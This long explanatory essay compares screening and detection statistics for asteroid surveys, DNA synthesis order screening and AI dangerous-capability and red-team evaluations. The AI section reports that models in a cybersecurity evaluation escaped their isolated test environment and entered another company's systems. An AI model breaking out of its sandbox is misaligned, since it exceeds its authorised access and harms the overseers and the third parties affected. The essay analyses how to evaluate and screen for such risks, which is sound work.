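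This method assumes that known and unknown asteroids are equally easy to see. Suppose there are 1,000 asteroids, of which 800 are easy to see and 200 are hard. Past surveys have found 720 of the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones, so the catalogue is 76% complete. A new survey detects half of the easy asteroids and a tenth of the hard ones, whether or not they are already known. Of the 420 asteroids it detects, 364 are known, so the method estimates completeness at 364/420, or 87%. This estimate is too high because the new survey tends to miss the same asteroids that earlier surveys missed.

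The other main method starts with a simulated population of asteroids. Astronomers calculate which of them a telescope would have detected, given its sensitivity, the weather and the parts of the sky it covered. If it would have detected 10% of the simulated asteroids of a certain size and orbit, and it found 50 real ones, there are probably about 500 in total. This corrects for hard-to-see orbits if the simulation includes them and represents the telescope accurately.

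Both methods also have to convert brightness into size. A visible-light telescope cannot easily distinguish a small, pale asteroid from a large, dark one. Astronomers often count everything above a certain brightness as larger than 140 m, but *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (2023) points out that many asteroids of that size are dark enough to fall below this limit. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024), based on a network of survey telescopes, puts the catalogue at about 39% complete with the usual brightness limit and 36% with a slightly fainter one chosen to match 140 m better.

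Revised population estimates have had a much larger effect. The formula in the 2003 study implies about 96,000 near-Earth objects larger than 140 m. Stokes, Barbee and colleagues put the number at about 25,000 in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (2017). The ATLAS estimate implies that astronomers know of some 11,000, which would be 11% of the older total and 44% of the newer one, a fourfold increase in estimated completeness without any new discoveries.

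Even the 1 km goal is less settled than NASA's announcement suggested. Before 2000, astronomers commonly assumed there were about 2,000 objects of that size, but Stokes and colleagues later estimated 934. The ATLAS study estimates 964 and puts completeness at 88%, give or take two or three points, so surveys may still have been just short of the goal 16 years after its deadline. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a population model based on another survey, notes that the re-detection method gives 96% and may be more accurate for such bright objects, because surveys have re-detected so many of them. The large number of re-detections reduces random error but does not remove the bias towards asteroids that are easy to see.

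### What a partial catalogue is worth

When astronomers find an asteroid, they calculate its orbit and check whether it could hit Earth in the next century. If it can't, it no longer contributes to the risk from unknown objects. If it can, there may be decades in which to deflect it, though that requires someone able and willing to do so.

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) simulated five million objects and estimated that one larger than 140 m hits Earth about every 11,000 years. If unknown objects are as dangerous on average as known ones, the chance that an unknown object hits Earth in the next century is about 0.6% when the catalogue is 36% complete and would be 0.09% at 90% completeness. Earlier estimates of the impact rate range from one in 2,000 years to one in 100,000, but the proportional reduction in risk does not depend on the impact rate.

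On this simple model, going from 30% to 40% completeness removes as much risk as going from 80% to 90%. Even a survey with low coverage is useful, because finding some asteroids does not make the others more likely to hit Earth. By contrast, DNA synthesis screening may be worthless below some minimum coverage, because a customer refused by one supplier can order from another that does not screen.

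Asteroid surveys also build on earlier work, whereas newborn screening programmes have to test every new baby and nuclear inspectors have to keep returning to the same stores. An asteroid with a well-measured orbit needs only occasional checks, and each new telescope adds to the existing catalogue. A survey that misses its deadline has therefore still removed part of the risk, although the rest lasts longer than planned.

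### The last ten per cent

Risk need not fall in step with the number of objects found. In the early years it usually falls faster, because large asteroids are both brighter and more destructive. Later the search slows down. Stokes and colleagues compared 28 possible new search systems with a continuation of the existing surveys. They measured each by the share of the risk from regional damage, as opposed to global effects, that the catalogue would remove. These are the results for the existing surveys and for one of the best new systems, an infrared telescope 1 m across at a point between Earth and the Sun:

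| | 2028 | 2033 | 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing surveys only | 59% | 61% | 64% |
| With the infrared telescope from 2023 | 84% | 90% | 94% |

After five years the telescope would be 25 percentage points ahead of the existing surveys. It would take another five years to add six points, and ten more years to add another four.

Some of the remaining objects are hard to find because of their orbits. *NEOMOD 2* describes asteroids that take about as long as Earth to go round the Sun, and so can stay out of view for years. Others can be seen well only in the southern sky, where surveys have had fewer telescopes. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* argues that undiscovered objects broadly have the same kinds of orbit as known ones, since otherwise every survey so far would have had to share an undetected bias. That is reassuring about the population as a whole, but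 if the orbits of the last tenth bring them close to Earth more often than average, finding 90% of the objects would remove less than 90% of the risk.

A few undiscovered large asteroids can also pose more risk than thousands of small ones. Stokes and colleagues estimated a residual risk of about 180 casualties a year in 2023, 95% of it from impacts with global effects. Better modelling had cut the estimated tsunami risk, more than half of the total in 2003, to almost nothing. Asteroids too small to have global effects now accounted for only about ten casualties a year, so removing 90% of that risk would prevent about nine. The team expected a new search to bring the total below 80, and most of that reduction would have to come from finding large asteroids along the way.

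This weakens the original argument for the 140 m goal, though not necessarily the case for the search. By 2033 the infrared telescope's benefits from reducing regional damage alone would total about $650 million, less than the $750 million cost of the cheapest system that could meet the goal. With global effects included, its benefits would reach $2.5 billion by 2028. The team kept the 140 m target, but given its figures, NASA should probably also report how many of the largest objects have not yet been found.

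### NEO Surveyor and the Rubin Observatory

Two independent estimates of current completeness at 140 m are 36%, from ATLAS, and 38%, from Grav, Mainzer and colleagues (2023). *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* obtained the second figure by simulating past and present surveys. When it was written, astronomers knew of more than 32,000 near-Earth objects of all sizes and were finding over 3,000 a year.

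NASA's NEO Surveyor is a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat, which makes dark ones much easier to find. NASA has committed to launching it by June 2028. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* gives a projected completeness of 82% at 140 m after five years, so on this schedule the survey would reach that level around 2033, more than 12 years after the deadline set by Congress. Grav and colleagues expect the telescope to detect 77% of the objects already in the catalogue. The other 23%, known only from earlier surveys, would add about nine percentage points to the final completeness.

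The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, will photograph the southern sky repeatedly for ten years. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) simulated that survey and predicted that it would discover about 127,000 near-Earth objects, with a completeness of 72.4% for those larger than 140 m. The Catalina Sky Survey, the most productive search so far, had discovered 16,112 near-Earth objects by November 2024.

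Neither Rubin nor NEO Surveyor is expected to reach 90% completeness alone. If Rubin missed 27.6% of the objects, NEO Surveyor missed 18%, and their misses were independent, together they would find about 95%. Some independence is plausible because visible-light and infrared telescopes have different weaknesses. However, a small asteroid that never comes close to Earth during either survey could escape both, so 95% is probably too optimistic. Both predictions come from simulations, and a delay or a fault would lower completeness.

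### 2024 YR4 and the objects below the threshold

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. It is about 60 m across, less than half the size threshold in the 2005 law. In February 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 rose to about 3%, the highest ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Within days, further observations ruled out any significant risk.

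The rise and sudden fall in the estimated chance of impact were normal. After early observations, the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the potential impact form a long line. If the line is one million km long and Earth, about 12,750 km wide, lies across it, the chance of a hit is roughly 1.3%. Better observations might shorten the line to 400,000 km. The chance then rises to 3.2% if Earth is still on the line, and drops to almost zero if it is not. Like a first positive result in newborn screening, an early warning needs a follow-up test, which for an asteroid means more observations.

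An object the size of 2024 YR4 could still destroy a city. NASA's advisers estimated a destructive radius of 17 km for asteroids about 62 m across. Roughly three-quarters of impacts of this size would kill ten people or fewer, because most of the planet is ocean or thinly populated, but about 1 in 28 would kill more than 100,000. In the advisers' tables, asteroids below 140 m cause about half of all expected deaths from land impacts. The 140 m threshold covered most of the regional hazard partly because the advisers then thought tsunamis from larger asteroids were so damaging.

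Lowering the threshold from 140 m to about 56 m would mean cataloguing nearly nine times as many potentially hazardous objects, most of them much fainter. *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024) found that NEO Surveyor's completeness for asteroids that pass close to the Sun would be low at 50 m and would exceed 90% only at a few hundred metres. The 2003 team expected that a survey designed for the 140 m goal would also catalogue about half of the potentially hazardous objects down to 50 m.

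For the rest, the team relied on warning. It estimated that a new search system would spot 60% to 90% of incoming 50 m objects days to months before impact, which is enough time to evacuate people but not to deflect the asteroid. If 2024 YR4 had been on course to hit Earth in December 2024, there would have been less warning than that.

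## DNA synthesis screening and suppliers that do not screen

Unlike asteroids, people who buy made-to-order DNA can avoid a screen, because anyone who expects one supplier to refuse can go to another.

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA chemically and ships it. Some laboratories make DNA themselves with a benchtop machine. In 2002, scientists in New York State reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA, without starting from live virus. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, suppliers began checking orders voluntarily around that time, partly so that any later regulation would be sensible.

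### What suppliers check

Software compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

Suppliers screen DNA orders in two stages, as in newborn screening. Software first flags orders that match pathogen DNA, and the supplier then checks the customer. The second check is needed because vaccine researchers order pathogen DNA for good reasons, so a match alone cannot identify a dangerous order. However, the customer check can also clear a dishonest buyer. If the software flags 95% of dangerous orders and the customer check recognises 90% of the people behind those flagged orders, the supplier stops only 85.5%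 of dangerous orders.

Defining a dangerous sequence is difficult too. A 2004 US law made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without authorisation, and counted any virus with at least 85% of its gene sequence as smallpox. Epstein and his co-authors note that this arguably included vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices to a serious felony.

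### A hazard with no measured base rate

Suppliers fear filling an order that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen. No publicly known attack has used DNA bought from a supplier, and nobody has measured how many orders come from people planning one. The 11 American SCID programmes could estimate a base rate and a sensitivity from 52 confirmed cases. DNA suppliers have no such cases, and routine screening does not produce them. No later test shows whether a refused customer was honest, and a wrongly passed order is discovered only if someone uses the DNA and investigators trace it.

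The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low today. If suppliers had filled 30 million orders without a known attack, the rule of three would put the rate of orders leading to an attack below 1 in 10 million, but most of those orders would date from years when building a virus took more skill than it does now.

Sensitivity is easier to measure than the base rate because testers can place their own orders as positive controls. A *Guardian* reporter did something similar in 2006, when he used an invented company name to buy a small fragment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London. Many suppliers then screened only some orders or none, so his purchase was better evidence of a gap in coverage than of faulty software. It was also only one order, and testers would need 59 realistic test orders without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a supplier catches at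 least 95% of dangerous orders.

Test results for screening software would need renewing as the software changes. In October 2025 researchers reported gaps in suppliers' software, and updates had narrowed the gaps before the study appeared, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members agree to screen, is often said to hold about 80% of the market. The figure comes from the November 2009 press release that announced the group, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. In it, five founding companies estimated their combined share of the world's gene synthesis capacity at about 80%. The trade magazine GEN repeated the number when it reported the launch.

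The estimate is 17 years old, and the companies that made it had an interest in looking large. The group's membership and the market have both changed since. The 2024 paper *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says only that the group represents "a majority of the global synthesis market".

Even in 2009, the figure measured the members' share of capacity, not coverage. Capacity is how much DNA a company could make, which may differ from how many orders it fills. The estimate was also for genes, whereas most suppliers in the mid-2000s sold much shorter pieces of DNA. True coverage could be higher than the members' share, because companies outside the group may screen carefully. It could also be lower, because a benchtop machine can make DNA without any order reaching a supplier.

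Coverage can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by capacity or by number of suppliers. If five large suppliers out of 50 screen orders and hold 80% of capacity, while the other 45 do not screen, coverage is 80% by capacity but only 10% by number of suppliers. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would usually reach one that does not screen.

### Random and informed buyers

Suppose that 80% of orders go to suppliers that screen, and that screening, including the customer check, stops 95% of dangerous orders. If a malicious buyer chooses a supplier at random, in proportion to its share of orders, the chance that screening stops the order is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. A buyer who knows which suppliers do not screen can order from one of them, which reduces that chance to zero.

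The programme's overall detection probability therefore depends on the share of malicious buyers who know which suppliers do not screen. Nobody has measured this share. If it is k, and at least one suitable supplier does not screen, the programme catches (1 − k) × 76% of all malicious buyers.

| Coverage | Sensitivity | Caught if no buyers are informed | Caught if half are | Caught if all are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
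| 80% | 95% | 76% | 38% | 0% |
| 80% | 99% | 79% | 40% | 0% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 45% | 0% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Better software adds three percentage points to the chance of catching an uninformed buyer, but it does not help catch an informed one, who orders from a supplier that does not screen. Raising coverage from 80% to 95% helps much more with uninformed buyers, but informed buyers still escape. Raising it from 95% to 100% increases the chance of catching an informed buyer from zero to 95%. In asteroid surveys, by contrast, the last few per cent of coverage usually remove no more risk than the first few.

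The table assumes that each buyer orders once. A buyer who is refused and then tries another supplier at random has another 24% chance of success. With up to three attempts, 56% of such buyers would obtain the DNA. If the first refusal led investigators to the buyer before the next order, the figure would stay at 24%, so a refusal is much less effective when the supplier doesn't report it.

### What partial coverage still achieves

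Partial screening works best against people who don't know the market. Someone acting on impulse, or with little experience of buying DNA, may well go to a large, familiar company. A better-informed buyer has to find out which companies screen, which takes time and may attract attention. Buyers who avoid screening may also be left with suppliers that are slow, expensive or unreliable. Nobody knows how many plots these obstacles would stop.

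This protection depends on the gaps being hard to find. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. One goal is that policies and disclosures should make it hard for a bad actor to tell which suppliers might let an order through. In the table's terms, the aim is to keep k low, much as nuclear inspectors keep their choice of cans secret.

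Keeping secret which suppliers do not screen conflicts with the openness that honest buyers need. If researchers may buy only from approved suppliers, they need a way to find out which suppliers are approved, and a malicious buyer can use the same information to identify the rest. A missing name is only a hint, since an unapproved supplier may still screen. But secrecy is a poor substitute for screening coverage, because one successful order is enough to show a malicious buyer which supplier to use.

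Screening also leaves records that investigators can use to identify a buyer before an attack or trace one afterwards. IGSC members agreed in 2009 to keep screening, customer and order records for at least eight years, and reserved the right to notify the authorities about suspicious orders. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by scientists, security experts and former White House officials, calls for both screening and record-keeping to be mandatory. The letter's text, copied in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, argues that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know their orders are traceable. This is plausible, but the deterrent is weakest for people who order from a supplier that neither screens nor keeps records.

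Leads are most useful if someone can combine them. In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed a clearing house that would investigate suspicious orders across all suppliers and contact law enforcement. Epstein and his co-authors observe that reporting a customer to the police is still difficult for a company, because customers expect it to protect their trade secrets.

### Rules from 2010 to November 2026

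In 2006 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended common screening standards and proposed that federal research money go only to users of suppliers that met them. The government instead chose voluntary guidance, which it could update more easily as the science changed. The Department of Health and Human Services published this guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023.

The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* of April 2024 tied screening to federal funding by requiring federally funded researchers to buy DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that met its conditions. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) explains that suppliers were to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) from April 2025, and of at least 50 from 13 October 2026. Sequences below the minimum length are outside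 the screen's coverage, regardless of how good the software is.

According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers could choose their own software and were to apply standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, "where available". They also vouched for their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that this left dangerous gaps, and calls for outside tests of how suppliers perform in practice.

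President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), calls for screening that is "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". The deadline passed without a replacement. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that promised guidance on the stricter rules due that month had still not appeared.

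The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Approved suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a NIST-verified system, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The screening systems must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could give investigators the combined view that Church wanted. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

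| US measure | Who has to comply | Required detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance of 2010 and 2023 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None |
| Framework of 2024 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | None |
| Policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Left to NIST |
| Senate bill S. 3741 | All gene synthesis suppliers | Left to the Commerce Department |

The older measures required or recommended screening, but a supplier could satisfy them without showing that its screening caught anything. The new policy comes closer to a performance target because NIST will test screening systems and suppliers with simulated dangerous orders. Whether it becomes one depends on the pass mark NIST chooses. Nuclear inspectors already have a specific figure, 90%, that critics can dispute.

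Monrad and colleagues propose that by 2030 more than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to the companies that screen, about 72% of all companies would both screen and pass the test. These targets count companies, so they don't measure the share of dangerous orders the industry would catch. The industry could also meet both targets while nearly one in five companies failed to screen both orders and customers, and an informed buyer could order from one of those.

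The main weakness of the November policy is that it does not cover buyers without federal funding. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, but that figure is a poor guide to the size of the gap, because someone planning an attack is much less likely than an ordinary researcher to hold a federal grant. Closing the gap depends on suppliers screening every customer. Companies that sell to buyers with and without federal funding may choose to screen them all, but they are not required to, and companies that sell only to buyers without it have little reason to screen.

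王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other reservations from American biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder and hopes it will push companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves out benchtop machines already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy those machines back but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do the work on time.

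Congress would have to pass a law to close the gap for private buyers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, and would set up a site at NIST for testing biosecurity tools (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup). Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* lists three other proposals: the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act and the Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act. NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 into one law covering every supplier that sells to American or foreign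 customers.

No country legally required screening when the *Common Global Baseline* paper appeared in 2024. Britain published voluntary guidance that October, and the European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would legally require suppliers in the European Union to screen. Both describe a screening process but set no target for the share of dangerous orders it should catch. An international technical standard, ISO 20688-2, has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) notes that countries are not obliged to adopt it. A buyer who can import DNA can avoid screening as long as one supplier in any country does not screen.

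### Cost and false alarms

Suppliers have objected mainly to the cost of having people examine flagged orders. In 2008 a German-led industry group drafted a code under which experts would review the closest match to each order. The following year two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing the experts with an automatic comparison against a preselected and continually updated list of dangerous sequences. The automatic comparison was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and the companies withdrew their proposal within months after criticism. Falling DNA prices have since made the problem worse by leaving less money from each sale to pay for a review.

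AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) replies that several screening tools are now free and that many companies favour a legal requirement. Free software lowers the cost of the first check, but companies must still pay staff to investigate matches. Gammack acknowledges that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning business away. He complains that a competitor that skips screening may win the sale, and he wants a federal law so that all suppliers bear the same burden. Large suppliers that already screen would gain from such a law, so their support does not prove that the burden is small for a new company.

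Lowering the minimum length for screening causes more false alarms, because a short sequence is more likely to match a pathogen by chance or to occur in harmless organisms too. Suppliers reportedly left pieces under 100 nucleotides unscreened in 2006 for this reason. Suppose a supplier handles a million orders a year, flags 0.5% of them and spends $100 on each review. The reviews cost $500,000, or 50 cents per order. If a lower minimum raised the flagged share to 2%, the cost would rise to $2 per order, which is trivial for a long gene but perhaps not for a short piece of DNA that sells for a few dollars.

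Whether the reviews are worthwhile depends on the loss ratio. The anthrax letters of 2001, which did not involve synthetic DNA, killed five people and cost more than $200 million in decontamination alone. Dividing $200 million by the $100 cost of a review gives a loss ratio of 2 million, so a review is worth its cost if the flagged order has more than about a 1 in 2 million chance of leading to such an attack. If one order in 10 million were malicious and the software flagged 95% of malicious orders, about 1 flagged order in 53,000 would be malicious. Reviews would then be well worth their cost if every malicious order led to an attack, but not if only one in a hundred did.

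A pandemic would change that conclusion. If the harm were $1 trillion, the threshold would drop to 1 in 10 billion, and reviews would be worth their cost even if the base rate were thousands of times lower than assumed. The argument for screening every order therefore depends much more on the small chance of a very large disaster than on attacks the size of the anthrax letters. A supplier pays for the review, but the public would bear almost all of the $1 trillion, so even a supplier that estimates the risk correctly has too little financial reason to review as many orders as the public would want.

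## What a test that finds nothing shows about an AI system

Before releasing a system, an AI company may run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the system can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. Unlike DNA suppliers, which screen orders from strangers, the company is screening its own product. But like them, it has no measured base rate and few true cases on which to check its tests.

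Sensitivity here depends mainly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the system's best performance. Coverage is the share of threat pathways (the different ways the system could contribute to a catastrophe) that they test. Suppose there are four equally likely pathways, and testers examine three of them, with a 90% chance of recognising a dangerous capability if it exists. The overall detection probability is 0.75 × 0.90, or 67.5%, but it is zero against an attacker who uses the untested pathway.

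### "Cannot" and "rarely"

A company whose tests find nothing may claim that the system cannot do something dangerous, or only that it does so less often than some rate p. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish a system's capabilities, which are roughly what it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. A system that can explain a weapon but refuses 999 of 1,000 requests has the capability, and its rate of harmful answers is 1 in 1,000.

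If an AI system succeeds at a task even once and testers can reproduce the success, the claim that it can't do the task is false, however many times it failed before. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes an example from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. That is stronger evidence of what the models could do than any number of earlier tests that found nothing. Testers still need to reproduce a success where they can, because a scoring mistake can look like one.

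A single harmful answer in a test proves that an AI system can produce one, but it can also be evidence that the system's rate of harmful answers is low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint by a researcher at the company APIsec, compares an unacceptable system that gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100 with an acceptable one that gives them to 1 in 200. Over 520 prompts, the unacceptable system would give about five harmful answers and the acceptable one two or three. Exactly one harmful answer is about seven times more probable with the acceptable system, so that result favors the lower rate.

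### No harmful answers in 520 prompts

AdvBench, a public test set, contains 520 prompts that try to draw out harmful answers. If a system gives no harmful answer to any of them, Kaur calculates with 95% confidence that its true rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. The calculation uses the exact form of the rule of three. At a rate of 0.57%, a service that received a million such requests would still give about 5,700 harmful answers.

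The calculation can also start from a rate that would be unacceptable and ask how often a system at that rate would pass.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Most of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are big enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 at this standard, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to rule out 1 in 1,000. Kaur assumes these rates instead of measuring them, and notes that nobody has good estimates for the most catastrophic kinds of harm. The table can show that a test was too small for a particular claim, but not that any real system is dangerous.

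The figures also assume that the prompts are independent. Testers often write a few templates and paraphrase each one many times, so a system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

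Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which Kaur reanalyses, stated that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report did not give the number of harmful ones. Readers can work out that about 1.2% of prompts produced a harmful response at least once, but not how often a user who sent one of those prompts would get one.

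A larger sample also doesn't help if the prompts are unlike those the system will receive. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the queries came mostly from ordinary users, and attackers may well write prompts that look like the test sets. There is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test sets with.

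### How strong the evidence has to be

The table uses the same 5% chance of wrongly passing a system whether a mistake would cause a scandal or a pandemic. Kaur instead derives the required strength of evidence from the consequences of a mistaken decision. The likelihood ratio measures that strength. It is the probability of the test result if the system is unacceptable, divided by the probability of the same result if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the system is unacceptable before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

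Let O be the prior odds that the system is unacceptable, and R the loss ratio, here the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Release has the lower expected loss when the odds of danger are below 1 ÷ R. A clean result is therefore strong enough if its likelihood ratio is no higher than

τ = 1 ÷ (R × O).

The same rule set the referral threshold for SCID.

If an unsafe release is 100 times as costly as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. The clean result must then be 100 times less probable with an unacceptable system than with an acceptable one. Kaur again assumes that the acceptable system has half the harm rate of the unacceptable one, which gives a likelihood ratio of

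[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

for n clean prompts. To bring this down to 0.01 takes 915 prompts when p is 1 in 100 and 92,097 when p is 1 in 10,000. With 520 prompts and a p of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, so a company that began with a 50% belief in danger should still have a 44% belief after a perfect result.

Errors in the loss ratio R have a limited effect on the number of prompts needed, because that number grows with the logarithm of R. Raising R from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the requirement at a rate of 1 in 100, from 915 prompts to 1,829. The definition of "acceptable" matters much more. With R at 100, the company needs 459 prompts if an acceptable system never gives a harmful answer, but about 4,560 if an acceptable system's rate of harmful answers is nine-tenths of the unacceptable rate.

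The prior odds are harder to defend because nobody has measured them. A company that puts the odds of danger at 1 to 100, with a loss ratio of 100, gets a τ of 1 and could release the system without any test. The formula would restrain a company that is already confident only if an outside body set the prior odds, or at least challenged them.

Kaur also keeps the loss ratio fixed as the harm rate changes. If each harmful answer does about the same damage, a system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 does a hundredth as much damage as one with a rate of 1 in 100, so its loss ratio should be a hundred times lower. The requirement of 92,097 prompts would then be far too high. A fixed ratio makes more sense when one answer could lead to a catastrophe and the system will receive millions of requests, since at least one harmful answer is nearly certain at either rate.

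### Stopping early and testing several capabilities

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply similar reasoning to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited negative results rest on too few trials to support the policy claims made with them. For instance, 100 trials without a success could not support a claim that the success rate is below 1%, because a system with a rate of exactly 1% would get that result 37% of the time.

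They also propose sequential tests, which can reach the same standard with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. A sequential test updates the likelihood ratio after each trial and stops when the evidence is strong enough in either direction. With an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100, an acceptable rate of 1 in 1,000, and a 5% limit on each kind of mistake, the system passes when the ratio falls to 1/19 and fails when it reaches 19. Each harmless answer multiplies the ratio by 0.991, and each harmful one by 10.

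Under these rules, a system passes if its first 326 answers are all harmless. One harmful answer raises the number of prompts needed to pass to 581, and the system fails immediately if two of its first 185 answers are harmful. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs about 630 prompts. For a system at the acceptable rate of harmful answers, the sequential test needs about 400 on average, more than a third fewer.

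Testers who use an ordinary confidence bound have to choose their stopping rule in advance. If they check the bound after every prompt and stop as soon as it meets their target, they will pass too many unsafe systems. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound that stays valid whenever testing stops, but its formula requires about 32,300 clean answers to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%. The formula is not designed for rare events, so testers who expect very few harmful answers would do better with a sharper method.

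Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly declaring one absent. If a company makes ten claims of absence, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi cover the usual corrections. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten. To claim that a capability appears in fewer than 1 in 100 trials, the company then needs 528 clean trials of that capability instead of 299.

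### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A company may be able to estimate how likely a rare behaviour is before it happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, so a prompt that produces a harmless answer in a test might still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call this chance the elicitation probability.

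The risk in a large deployment comes mostly from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to follow a pattern. If q is the highest elicitation probability expected among n prompts, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln(q) by roughly the same factor. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts.

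Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 attempts, and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. If q is the best prompt's success rate, −ln(q) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again for each of the two tenfold increases from 1,000 to 100,000 prompts gives 3.89, so the best of 100,000 should work about 2% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer to each would probably have found nothing.

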